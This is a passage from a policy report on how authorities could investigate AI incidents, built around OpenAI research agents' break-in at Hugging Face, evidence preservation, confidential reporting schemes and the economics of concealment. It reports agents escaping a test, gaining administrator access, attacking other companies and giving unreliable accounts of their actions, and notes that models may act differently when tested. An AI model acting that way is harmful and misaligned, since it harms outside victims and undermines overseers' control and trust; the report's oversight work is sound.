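| Why many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July | Time | Probably, if OpenAI's system logs show it |
| Whether the AI tools used for the analysis made mistakes | Time and skill | No |
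| Missing or unreliable parts of the agents' records | Missing records | No |
| Training details and quantities removed from the report | OpenAI's right to redact | Only if the investigator could also publish them |

The first gap is the most important for anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to account. An internal team had noticed the agents' messages in May, but OpenAI's technical report says that in early July their significance was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". That leaves open what the team understood, whom it told and whether other managers knew. A few weeks of internal messages would probably show this, and Hawley has asked for them. An investigator who could question staff under oath could have pursued the point without OpenAI's agreement.

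An authority with the power to choose the period might also have recovered records from before the attack. OpenAI told the investigators that it had switched to a new Artifactory server on 6 July and that this had erased the agents' earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch. However, OpenAI also reports that it preserved the old server's storage on 5 July, and it dates the first message on that server to 12 May. Both statements can be true, since a new server can start empty while a copy of the old one remains in storage, and an authority could have demanded that copy.

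Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's statements for several points, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July. They found no sign that either statement was false. But a company that misleads METR risks its reputation, whereas deliberately misleading a federal investigator may be a crime, and a company that misleads the AI Office risks a fine.

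The investigators worked by invitation, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They say this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a right of entry would not have had that worry.

### Time, skill and computing power

Investigators with the power to compel disclosure would still have had transcripts just as long to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and 130,000 hours for all 1,300, or about 65 years of full-time work.

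The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. According to the National Law Review commentary, the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA recommend having people verify the key facts and cross-checking with models from outside the family under investigation. An authority that depended on the developer for its tools would find this cross-checking hard to do.

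Safety filters on commercial models can also block the analysis of evidence. They stopped Hugging Face's first attempt to analyse the attack because the logs were full of real attack commands. The METR team had the same problem until OpenAI removed the filters for it. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines. An investigating body would need a similar arrangement in place before its first case.

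An investigating body would also need money for computing. The METR team estimates that six days of analysis used $400,000 of computing, so the Chemical Safety Board's entire annual budget of about $14 million would pay for about 35 such analyses. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry, tracing the behaviour back to particular training runs, could take weeks or months, but a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

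### The affected party's logs

Hugging Face reconstructed much of the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out the timeline and which credentials the intruder had touched. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

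Hugging Face's later, more extensive reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to the company's account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs in an outside computing environment that the agents had used, then matched them with logs from its own platform. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), which credits Hugging Face with making the exact dates of the attack public.

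Hugging Face's reconstruction starts two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. OpenAI could describe what its agents had tried, while Hugging Face could tell from how its servers had responded which data had left them and which stolen credentials still worked. Even the METR team, which had 1,300 transcripts, relied on timelines from both companies for the technical sequence of the attack.

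The two sets of records also showed who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its agents had collected. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already cancelled them while responding to the break-in on its own systems. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had just found.

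If Hugging Face had refused to share anything, an investigator at OpenAI could still have read the agents' transcripts. But the investigator would have had to rely on the agents' own accounts of what they had achieved, which were unreliable in places, and might have missed customers whose data the agents exposed without mentioning it. Hosting companies could have supplied some of the missing evidence, since the agents had passed through their systems too.

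A subpoena could have secured Hugging Face's logs, but an Article 91 request could not. An authority that cannot compel the affected party has to persuade it, probably best by asking for less. For example, it could ask the payroll company only for the log entries from the day of the break-in that involve the intruder's addresses, with employees' names and salaries removed. If the company still refused, the authority could report on the developer's conduct and state that it had not verified the damage.

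### Duties to keep evidence

American aviation rules require an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage and recorders from the moment of an accident. The operator may move wreckage to rescue people or prevent further damage, but it should first record where everything lay, if possible. No American law requires AI developers to preserve evidence in a comparable way from the moment an agent escapes.

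General law fills part of the gap. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant records, and a court can penalise it for losing them. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not begun, is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. But both rules depend on what the company expected or intended. If the payroll developer's software deletes transcripts after a week, and nobody notices the break-in until the ninth day, the developer has probably broken neither rule.

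The EU AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must keep automatic logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later finding about the incident's causes. These rules do not cover a general-purpose model in a test. Under the Code of Practice, signatories should keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, but that documentation can be a summary without the raw logs.

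The October practices come closest to listing what to keep. They call for developers to preserve weights, intermediate checkpoints, test environments, network logs, and actions that a control blocked, to the extent that an investigation needs them. Logs should have reliable timestamps, resist tampering, and be inaccessible to agents. The practices also recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the affected party's responders.

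OpenAI's records would have fallen short on at least two of these points, and a subpoena cannot fix records that were unreliable when the developer saved them. The transcripts gave times only for the start and end of each run, so the METR team had to estimate when each action took place. Its estimates were usually within a minute, but a few were off by hours. OpenAI also copied the agents' messages on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the system that stored them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

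Preserving evidence can also conflict with stopping the damage. The practices call for developers to rebuild compromised environments. OpenAI did this on 20 July, when it wiped and reinstalled machines and began rebuilding the affected systems. Wiping a machine destroys any traces that nobody has copied. The aviation rule suggests containing the danger first, then copying what is there, then repairing. Copying may take hours, and the company has to keep the machine disconnected but intact until it is finished.

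An authority that learns of an incident early could order the developer to keep everything while the authority decides whether to open a case. American law already requires email and cloud providers to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, when a government body asks, even without a court order. This requirement would help preserve the records of hosting companies whose systems an AI agent passed through. It probably doesn't cover a developer's records of its own tests, so a law on AI incidents would have to add them. GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must keep would also help, because an order to preserve records is no use if the developer never made them.

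Keeping every record can conflict with privacy law, because transcripts and logs may contain personal data that companies must not keep longer than they need. The National Law Review commentary advises companies to reconcile the October practices with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident. A short automatic freeze on deletion, followed by a decision on what the investigation needs, would limit the conflict.

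### Lawyers and trade secrets

OpenAI's outside lawyers were central to its response, and OpenAI says it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help the lawyers. Companies often investigate data breaches this way, partly because it may let them withhold the results from opponents in court.

In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice, and the work-product rule covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither covers the underlying facts, so an engineer who can decline to say what she told the company's lawyer still cannot use the privilege to avoid saying what she saw on her screen.

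Involving a lawyer also doesn't automatically protect a report from disclosure. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report that the security firm Mandiant had written on the bank's 2019 data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons anyway. An AI developer that has to find out how its agent escaped before it can safely resume testing might have to hand over its report for the same reason.

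The strength of privilege also depends on who is requesting the evidence. Congressional committees do not consider themselves bound by it, though they often respect it. In EU competition cases, privilege does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. The courts have not settled whether the same rule would apply under the AI Act.

Privilege is therefore a smaller obstacle for an authority that can get the original logs and question the engineers than for one that relies on the developer's reports. It could still make the records worse if lawyers advise engineers to write less down. The October practices do not mention privilege. One remedy would be to require every developer to produce a factual timeline that it cannot claim as privileged and that leaves out the lawyers' assessment of liability.

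Trade secrets restrict what an authority may publish more than what it may see. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without authorisation, and the AI Act obliges officials to keep them confidential. The METR team also saw much more than it could publish. OpenAI removed, among other things, some context about how the research model was trained and used. That context may help explain why the agents behaved as they did, so secrecy could affect what other developers learn about the cause, which is the finding they most need. An authority could describe the cause in general terms, for instance that training had rewarded persistence too heavily, without revealing the details of the training method.

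### Handling a model that has already escaped

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the work involving the family of research models, and then moved the weights into restricted storage. OpenAI told the METR team that it had also encrypted the model behind most of the attack and that its own researchers could no longer use it. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just broken into another company, and unlike deletion, it preserved the weights. But it also meant that the investigators could not run new tests on the model and had to rely on records of what it had done.

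A legal power could have given investigators access to the evidence. In the EU, a right to the same access as the developer's employees would not have helped, because those employees had no access to it, but the Commission can also ask for the model's weights.

If an authority took a copy of the model, there would be a second place to steal it from. In most cases the authority could instead test the model at the developer's premises, on machines with no connection to any other network. The authority's own staff would choose the tests and watch them run. The simulated targets would have to be convincing, because a model may behave differently if it detects a test. The machines should not contain working passwords to real systems.

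The authority would also need to know that it was testing the right model. On discovering an incident, the developer could immediately compute a hash of the weights, a short code derived from the whole file, and send the hash to the authority. Changing even one weight would produce a different code. Months later, the authority could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had substituted a better-behaved checkpoint, without ever having held the weights.

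One rerun would prove little, since a language model's output is usually partly random. If the payroll agent broke out in 3% of runs, an investigator who reran it ten times would have about a 74% chance of never seeing a breakout. The reruns would also need the same tools, instructions and time limits as the original, so the developer has to preserve those settings along with the weights.

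## Publishing findings and limiting their use against those who report

Once an authority has the logs, the model and the engineers' testimony, it has to decide who else may see them. In the payroll case, an engineer who admits that she ignored an alert may fear for her job, the payroll company may fear for its customers, and the developer may fear a lawsuit that her admission could support. A law can protect all of them without letting any of them stop the investigation, but each protection has a drawback.

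| Protection | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity for the reporter | Hides who told the authority | If even the authority doesn't know who it was, it can't ask further questions |
| Secrecy of the affected party's name | Stops customers and attackers from connecting the incident with the company | People whose data the incident exposed may not realise that the report concerns them |
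| Use restriction | Keeps material given to the investigator away from courts or regulators | An injured party has to prove the same facts from other evidence |
| Safe harbour | Reduces or cancels a penalty in return for a prompt, full report | Some violations go unpunished, including some the regulator would have found anyway |
| Separation of investigator and regulator | Sends reports to a body that cannot punish anyone | The body that knows about a danger cannot order anyone to remove it |

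### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over licences, began receiving the reports instead.

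A pilot, controller or mechanic who has made or seen a mistake sends NASA a form with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it without keeping a copy. They also remove other identifying details, such as the airline's name, before the report enters a public database. According to *flight recorders without immunity*, an article by the software company TinyFish, the system has received more than a million reports and has never exposed a reporter's identity.

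The returned strip is useful if the FAA later discovers the mistake on its own. For example, if a pilot flew at the wrong altitude, reported it to NASA within ten days and produces the strip, the FAA can still record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. FAA rules also forbid the agency to use the report as evidence against the pilot.

TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) lists crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders as exclusions from the immunity. Repeat offenders are people the FAA has found to have broken its rules in the previous five years. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB without removing the names.

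The exclusion of accidents matters most for AI. The NASA system collects reports of near misses and small errors, while the NTSB investigates crashes under its own powers. The NASA system would suit a case in which an agent found an open route and stopped, but not the payroll break-in, because that harmed an outsider.

NASA also doesn't verify most reports. It can warn that several crews have confused the same two runways, but it can't say how often this happens, because it doesn't know how many other crews made the same mistake and didn't report it.

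### Who should receive the reports

The EU did not copy this separation for AI, since the AI Office both receives developers' reports and does most of the enforcement work.

The United States has not yet decided who should receive incident reports. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed putting a voluntary reporting hub at NIST, partly because NIST, like NASA, does not enforce rules against the companies it works with. It estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. However, the hub's staff could share incidents with the Justice Department and the FTC, subject to unspecified "steps" to minimise retribution. NASA gives the FAA no such access to ordinary reports, and a developer's lawyer would probably see this sharing as a reason not to report.

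Hoefer writes that the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force has since chosen Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process. A defence department cannot fine a developer for a careless test, but a developer might still hesitate to tell it about failures because it is a large potential customer for AI.

Separation can involve more than one channel. According to Wei and Heim, the FAA ran at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. An AI authority could likewise have one channel for developers' mandatory reports and another, run by someone else, for engineers and contractors who want to report a near miss.

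### Safe harbour for a company

A safe harbour for AI needs different conditions from the FAA's immunity, which protects individual people, because it would mostly protect companies. A developer could, for example, pay half the normal fine if it reported an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. It would lose the reduction if its report left out something important that the developer knew, as Cruise's crash reports did.

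The main drawback is that a developer may get a discount for reporting an incident that was about to become public anyway. If the payroll company has already traced the attack and called the police, the authority learns little from the developer's report. A law could reserve the full discount for incidents the authority had not yet heard of, and offer a smaller one for useful details about the others.

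Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the Super Intelligence Force has urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, and its report needs confirmation. Even if the report is correct, the policy would be weaker than a statutory safe harbour because a later administration could reverse it, and it would not bind state attorneys general or stop the payroll company from suing.

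### The NTSB's reports in court

American law bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. A widow who sues an airline cannot read the jury the board's conclusion that poor maintenance caused the crash. She can use the investigators' factual reports, which the board's rules treat separately. She can also call the mechanics as witnesses and hire an expert to examine the wreckage. The investigators may testify about what they observed but not about who or what they think was to blame.

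This rule keeps the board's opinion from deciding the lawsuit, but it does little to protect the people who gave evidence. The NTSB normally publishes much of its evidence, including summaries or transcripts of interviews. The rule also covers only lawsuits for damages, so it does not stop a prosecutor or the FAA from reading the report. If Congress copied only this rule for AI, the developer's engineer could find her interview published online.

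### Witness statements under Annex 13

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, protects witnesses more directly. It sets the standards for accident investigations, under which investigators must not release certain records for any purpose except the investigation. These include witness statements, cockpit voice recordings, private medical information and the investigators' own analysis. The investigating authority must also keep the names of the people involved from the public.

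A country designates an authority, often a court, that can allow disclosure despite this protection if the benefits outweigh the damage to this investigation and future ones. Suppose a prosecutor wants a pilot's statement because he suspects the pilot was drunk. The court would ask whether the prosecutor could prove this another way, perhaps with a blood test, and whether releasing the statement would make other pilots stop talking to investigators.

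Countries can also notify the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that maintains the annex, that their own law differs. The United States has done so because its law and practice favour publishing the evidence. An AI law would have to choose between publishing transcripts, which lets outsiders check the investigators' reasoning, and keeping them secret, which makes it safer for an engineer to criticise her managers.

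### England's safe space

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work in October 2023, investigates risks to patients in England. It can enter hospitals, demand documents and require people to answer questions, and obstructing it can be a crime. In return, the law forbids it to disclose what it collects, except in limited circumstances, an arrangement known as the "safe space".

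A nurse might tell the HSSIB that she gave the wrong dose because two drugs had almost identical labels. The investigators can use her answer to recommend different labels, but they normally can't give it to her employer, the police or the patient's lawyers. The investigators may disclose protected material if necessary to address a serious and continuing risk to patients. Others can apply to the High Court for disclosure, and the court weighs the interests of justice against the harm to future investigations. The HSSIB's reports are normally inadmissible in proceedings to decide civil or criminal liability.

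Keeping what investigators learn confidential mainly disadvantages patients and their families. Action against Medical Accidents, a charity that supports them, objected that investigators might learn what had happened to a patient and be unable to tell the family. The hospital must still be open with the family and hand over medical records, but those records may not explain why, for example, a nurse chose the wrong drug.

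The exception for continuing risk would matter more for AI than for hospitals. If an engineer told investigators that the same test environment was running at three other companies, the investigators would need to warn those companies that day. They could do this without revealing who had told them.

England may also weaken the separation between investigator and regulator. In July 2025 a review for the government by Penny Dash recommended moving the HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. It also recommended keeping the investigators as a distinct unit. The law could preserve the safe space, but a nurse might trust it less if the investigator and the inspector had the same employer.

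### What happened in Denmark

Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own mistakes, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom of information law. In 2001, parliament created a confidential system that required controllers to report certain incidents within 72 hours. They could be punished for failing to report, but those who did report were safe from punishment unless the incident had ended in an accident or involved something such as gross negligence or drug use.

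The figures usually cited for Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, are about 15 reports in the year before the change and about 980 in the year after. Most of the increase must have come from incidents that controllers would not have reported under the old rules, since the number of actual incidents cannot have grown 65-fold in a year.

The comparison shows less clearly which part of the reform caused the increase. Parliament promised confidentiality and immunity, but it also threatened to punish controllers who failed to report. The reform drew publicity, and managers encouraged controllers to report. No similar group of controllers was working under the old rules for comparison.

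The two totals may also count different things. Some accounts suggest that the earlier figure covered mainly cases in which aircraft came too close together, and that reports of those cases rose to 40 or 50 a year, which would be roughly a threefold increase. Much of the rest would then be smaller events that the old system had not collected.

Denmark's experience nevertheless shows that a duty to report and protection from punishment can work together. It is weaker evidence for AI developers, because immunity from a regulator's fine would remove only a small part of the risk they take by reporting. An air traffic controller who reports a mistake risks a job or a licence, while a developer risks a fall in its share price, lost contracts and large lawsuits.

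### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies, proposed a private reporting system for AI incidents called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The alliance had formed on 27 July, six days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in. It grew from about two dozen founding members to more than 120 organisations within about a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

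Under the draft, members would report an incident if an AI system broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that believing an environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it". This rule would cover Anthropic's break-ins through the faulty test environments.

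The draft sets these deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe:

- as soon as possible, tell the affected organisations
- within 72 hours, tell customers about a credible exposure of their data
- within four business days, send SAFE a confidential report
- within 30 days, publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate and subject to legal, security and investigative limits
- within 90 days, report on repairs

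These deadlines are stricter in some ways than the laws. California's law, for instance, does not require a developer to tell the affected party. If OpenAI had followed the draft in the Medicare case, with the deadlines counted from 12 August, SAFE would have received a report by 18 August. The preliminary public report would have been due on 11 September, one day after OpenAI actually sent its first email to Services Australia.

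But OpenAI is not a member. In October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that Google, Anthropic and Meta had still not joined either. Agents from all four companies had broken into other organisations. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu that hundreds of companies were waiting to be vetted by the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that runs the alliance. He also conceded that some members would ask whether sharing was best for their own company.

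Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". They might see which failures recur, but they could not direct an inquiry or decide what SAFE publishes. It is less clear what would stop an observer from using what it learned. The draft provides that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights", as TinyFish quotes it, and Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour. A regulator could therefore demand the logs a member had preserved for SAFE, and a victim's lawyers could seek them in court.

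A private alliance could not create such protection by itself. Its members can promise not to use one another's reports in lawsuits, but only a law or a court order can bind regulators and others outside the alliance. According to Axios, the alliance is counting on companies to take part without it, because cybersecurity teams already share information about attacks. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback".

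NASA's system excludes accidents and works mainly from what people write. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names it as a model but wrongly describes it as a way to analyse flight accidents. An Nvidia executive likewise compared an agent's logs to a flight recorder. Flight recorders are used in accident investigations, a separate part of aviation safety in which the NTSB can demand the recorder whether or not the airline agrees.

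SAFE would still complement compulsory investigation. It could collect near misses that no law covers and that a small board has no time to study, and it could pass warnings across borders without waiting for governments to agree. But it cannot replace compulsory investigation, because a developer can decline to join, leave after an embarrassing incident, or send an incomplete report that nobody has the power to check.

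### Whether protection lets a negligent developer escape

Suppose the payroll developer's engineer tells a safety investigator that her manager knew about the open route and ran the test anyway. Under a use restriction, the payroll company's lawyers cannot quote her statement. If it is the best evidence of negligence, the authority may have helped the developer avoid paying for harm it caused.

The usual reply is that the restriction protects only the statement, not the facts. The lawyers can still demand the manager's emails and question the engineer under oath. She cannot refuse to say what she knows merely because she has already told the investigator. A 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure likewise keeps a company's report to the government out of court, but not the records that the company would have had anyway.

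This reply is convincing in aviation, where wreckage and recordings usually survive. It is weaker for AI, because the developer holds most of the evidence and may delete it, and because victims who don't know about the break-in won't demand anything. For AI, the reply therefore depends on a duty to preserve the original records and notify the victims.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether a prosecutor may use a protected statement to find other evidence. If the engineer mentions an email, a narrow restriction would stop the prosecutor from quoting her but let him obtain the email. A broad restriction would exclude the email too, unless he could show he found it independently. The broad version makes it safer for her to talk, but interviews could then be used to keep evidence from prosecutors. For a developer, a narrow restriction that does not protect lies or deliberate harm seems better.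 An individual whom the authority compels to answer has a stronger claim to the broad version in a criminal case, because she could not stay silent.

### Comments on a draft

Investigators make mistakes, so most safety bodies let others check a draft. Under Annex 13, the investigating country sends its draft to the other countries involved, including those where the aircraft was designed and built. They normally have 60 days to comment. The investigators must then either change the report or, if the commenting country wishes, attach its comments. The HSSIB must let people comment if a report could harm them. The NTSB lets companies taking part in an investigation propose findings, but it excludes the companies from its final analysis.

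In the payroll case, the developer, the payroll company and the contractor could each receive the parts that concern them. Two or three weeks would be better than 60 days because other companies may still be using the faulty environment. The authority could correct errors and publish any remaining disagreement beside its own conclusion, but none of the three should be able to delete a finding. OpenAI had more control over the METR inquiry because it could remove any non-public information.

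### Redaction and naming

A public report should omit material such as working passwords, personal data and instructions for exploiting an unrepaired flaw. Those instructions should be withheld only until a repair is widely installed, because they are much less dangerous after that. The NTSB's law offers a useful rule for trade secrets. The board can publish information related to one if this is necessary to protect health and safety, but it must first notify the company and let it comment. An AI authority could also state the reason for each redaction, so that readers would know whether it had removed a password or a training method.

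OpenAI lets the organisations that its agents affected decide whether it names them. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, described this policy in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, and said that OpenAI otherwise publishes a general account of what it found and did. A public authority could start from the same rule, because the payroll company did not choose to take part in the test and other developers can learn about the faulty default without knowing the company's name.

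The authority should be able to override that choice if people need the name to protect themselves. Employees whose salary records the agent copied can watch for fraud only if they know their employer was involved. The authority could often have the company tell them privately, and publish the name only if the company refused or could not reach them. But if an agent has tampered with a company's software, thousands of unknown users may need a public warning. A government agency also has a weaker claim to secrecy than a private company, because citizens cannot take their health records to a competitor and are entitled to judge how the agency protected those records.

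When an authority publishes its findings can matter as much as whether it names the company. The October practices for AI developers recommend sharing details with the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An authority could publish a warning about the test environment within days and decide later whether to name the payroll company, since it can't take back a name once it has published it.

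### Following up recommendations

Safety investigators usually recommend changes and leave others to order them. In EU aviation, the recipient of a recommendation has 90 days to say what it has done or plans to do, or why it will do nothing. The investigators then have 60 days to say whether they find the answer adequate. The NTSB publicly classifies the answers it receives as acceptable or unacceptable. This puts pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, but Tesla's long silence shows that a company can ignore it.

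An AI authority could set a shorter deadline, perhaps 30 days, and legally require an answer even if it could not require the change. It would also need to check the answer, because a developer that reports a repair may have changed the setting only in its own copy of the environment and not in the contractor's template, as happened in the payroll case.

According to the Linux Foundation, SAFE, as proposed, could publish reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations along with its recommendations. An authority could do the same after a compulsory investigation. For the payroll break-in, it could release a short program that tries to reach the internet from inside the rented environment and reports whether it succeeds. The third company could run the program before its next test, and the authority could ask the contractor to show that every new copy of the environment passes.

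## Whether compulsory investigation reduces reporting

An authority can release such a program only if it has heard of the break-in. The main objection to compulsory investigation is that fewer people will report incidents if every report leads to an investigation they cannot stop. Even without a fine, an investigation can deter reporting because it takes up engineers' time, exposes secrets and may help the company's opponents in court.

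The objection covers three kinds of behaviour, which need different remedies. A developer may hide an incident it knows about. It may also avoid learning of incidents, for example by leaving its logs unread. An affected party may keep quiet to avoid being drawn into an inquiry. In the payroll case, the developer might hide the break-in it noticed after nine days, the developer might never check what the agent did, or the payroll company might decide not to call anyone.

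### When it pays to hide an incident

In a simple model, an investigation costs a developer C, including staff time, legal fees and lost business. If the developer reports an incident, it pays C. If it says nothing, the authority discovers the incident anyway with probability q, and the developer then pays C plus a penalty S for concealment, so the expected cost of saying nothing is q(C + S). A developer that cares only about cost will report if C is less than q(C + S), which means that S must exceed C(1 − q)/q.

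The numbers in the table are illustrative, in millions of dollars.

| Cost of being investigated (C) | Chance of discovery without a report (q) | Penalty needed for concealment (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | More than 30 |
| 10 | 50% | More than 10 |
| 5 | 25% | More than 15 |
| 10 | 95% | More than about 0.5 |

Doubling the chance of discovery in the first row reduces the necessary penalty more than halving the cost of the investigation does. The last row resembles aviation, where an airline can hardly hide a crash and gains almost nothing by trying. The fact that airlines report crashes to the NTSB is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI developer would report a break-in that only its own logs record.

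Some existing penalties look small beside these numbers. If an investigation cost $10 million, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for failing to report would be enough to deter this only if the chance of discovery were above 91%. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. If it expected to pay the maximum, the fine would outweigh the cost of a €10 million investigation even with a 2% chance of discovery.

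Compulsory powers can also raise the chance of discovery. Suppose that without an investigator, reporting an incident costs a developer $2 million in bad publicity, and an unreported incident has a 10% chance of coming out. To make reporting the less expensive choice, the penalty for concealment, added to the bad publicity, must exceed $18 million. If a new board raises the cost of reporting to $10 million, an $18 million penalty is enough only if the chance of discovery is above about 36%. A board would probably make concealment more common if it investigated the incidents it heard about but never looked for others, though it could make concealment less common if it checked developers' logs and followed up tips from affected parties.

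The objection also assumes that the board investigates every report, which a small board could not manage. Suppose it investigates one in ten reports of minor incidents, but every concealed incident it discovers. With C at $10 million and q at 25%, reporting a minor incident costs $1 million on average and concealing it costs $2.5 million, even with no penalty for concealment. The objection still holds for serious incidents, which the board would always investigate.

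### What a confession normally buys

The model is a version of a well-known result in the economics of law enforcement. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) consider people who have done something harmful and can confess and receive a fixed sanction, r. If they stay silent, the authority examines them with probability p and imposes a larger sanction, s, on those it catches. They confess if r is no more than ps. For example, someone who faces a sanction of 40 and a one-in-four chance of examination will confess if the sanction for confessing is 10 or less. This matches the first row of the table, where being investigated brings a loss of 10 and concealment adds 30.

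Setting r equal to ps leaves the deterrent unchanged, because a wrongdoer expects to lose the same amount whether or not they report. The authority saves money, since it doesn't need to examine anyone who has confessed. Under compulsory investigation, however, a report starts an examination, so the authority loses that saving and anyone who reports also bears the burden of being examined. But Kaplow and Shavell treat an examination purely as an expense of catching people. A safety investigation also produces knowledge that other developers can use, and a confession may not contain that knowledge if the developer has misunderstood the cause.

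The theory also helps to set the size of a safe harbour. The reduction in penalty for confessing must be at least s(1 − p), so it should be large when the authority has little evidence and small when it is about to identify the culprit anyway.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why many people still don't confess. The discount may be too small, or people may underestimate the risk or size of the sanction. Some don't realise they committed a violation. Others know that in their own circumstances the authority is unlikely to find out.

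An AI developer will often be in that last position. Yet in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed. The model leaves out other reasons a company might report, such as fearing a leak, valuing its reputation for safety or wanting to prevent further break-ins. It is probably more useful for understanding how incentives change behaviour than for predicting what any particular company will do.

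### Not looking for incidents

A penalty for concealing incidents does nothing about a developer that never looks for them, because a company can't conceal what it doesn't know. The penalty may even discourage developers from looking, since knowing about an incident becomes a legal risk.

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) analyses this problem for companies whose employees break the law, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) restates the argument with an example. If a company doesn't monitor its staff, five employees break the law and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each offence, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor them, only three break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring.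 The company therefore doesn't monitor, and a larger fine would only increase the difference between the two expected totals.

In this example, monitoring prevents some offences but exposes the company to punishment for the rest. With other numbers, prevention could outweigh that exposure, and the company would choose to monitor. An AI developer has a similar reason to monitor its tests live, because it can then stop an agent before it does damage. That reason is much weaker for old logs, since reading them can't prevent incidents that have already happened.

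Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs was such a search, and it found three incidents. If each had automatically triggered a separate $10 million investigation, the review would have cost the company $30 million more than leaving the logs unread. A single inquiry into the shared cause would have reduced that to $10 million. The review also exposed a fault that could have caused further break-ins, so even a company concerned only with money would have a reason to search.

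Companies have had reason to fear that auditing themselves could lead to penalties. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, note that a company's own audit may make a regulator more likely to detect a problem, for instance because a disgruntled employee learns of it. After the brewer Coors audited itself, Colorado penalised it for violations that the audit had uncovered.

Arlen and Kraakman propose basing liability partly on whether the company did its duty to monitor, investigate and report. In their example, proper monitoring costs $1 million and the fine is $2 million. A company that doesn't monitor expects to pay one fine, or $2 million. If the law excuses companies that monitor properly, they pay only the $1 million for monitoring.

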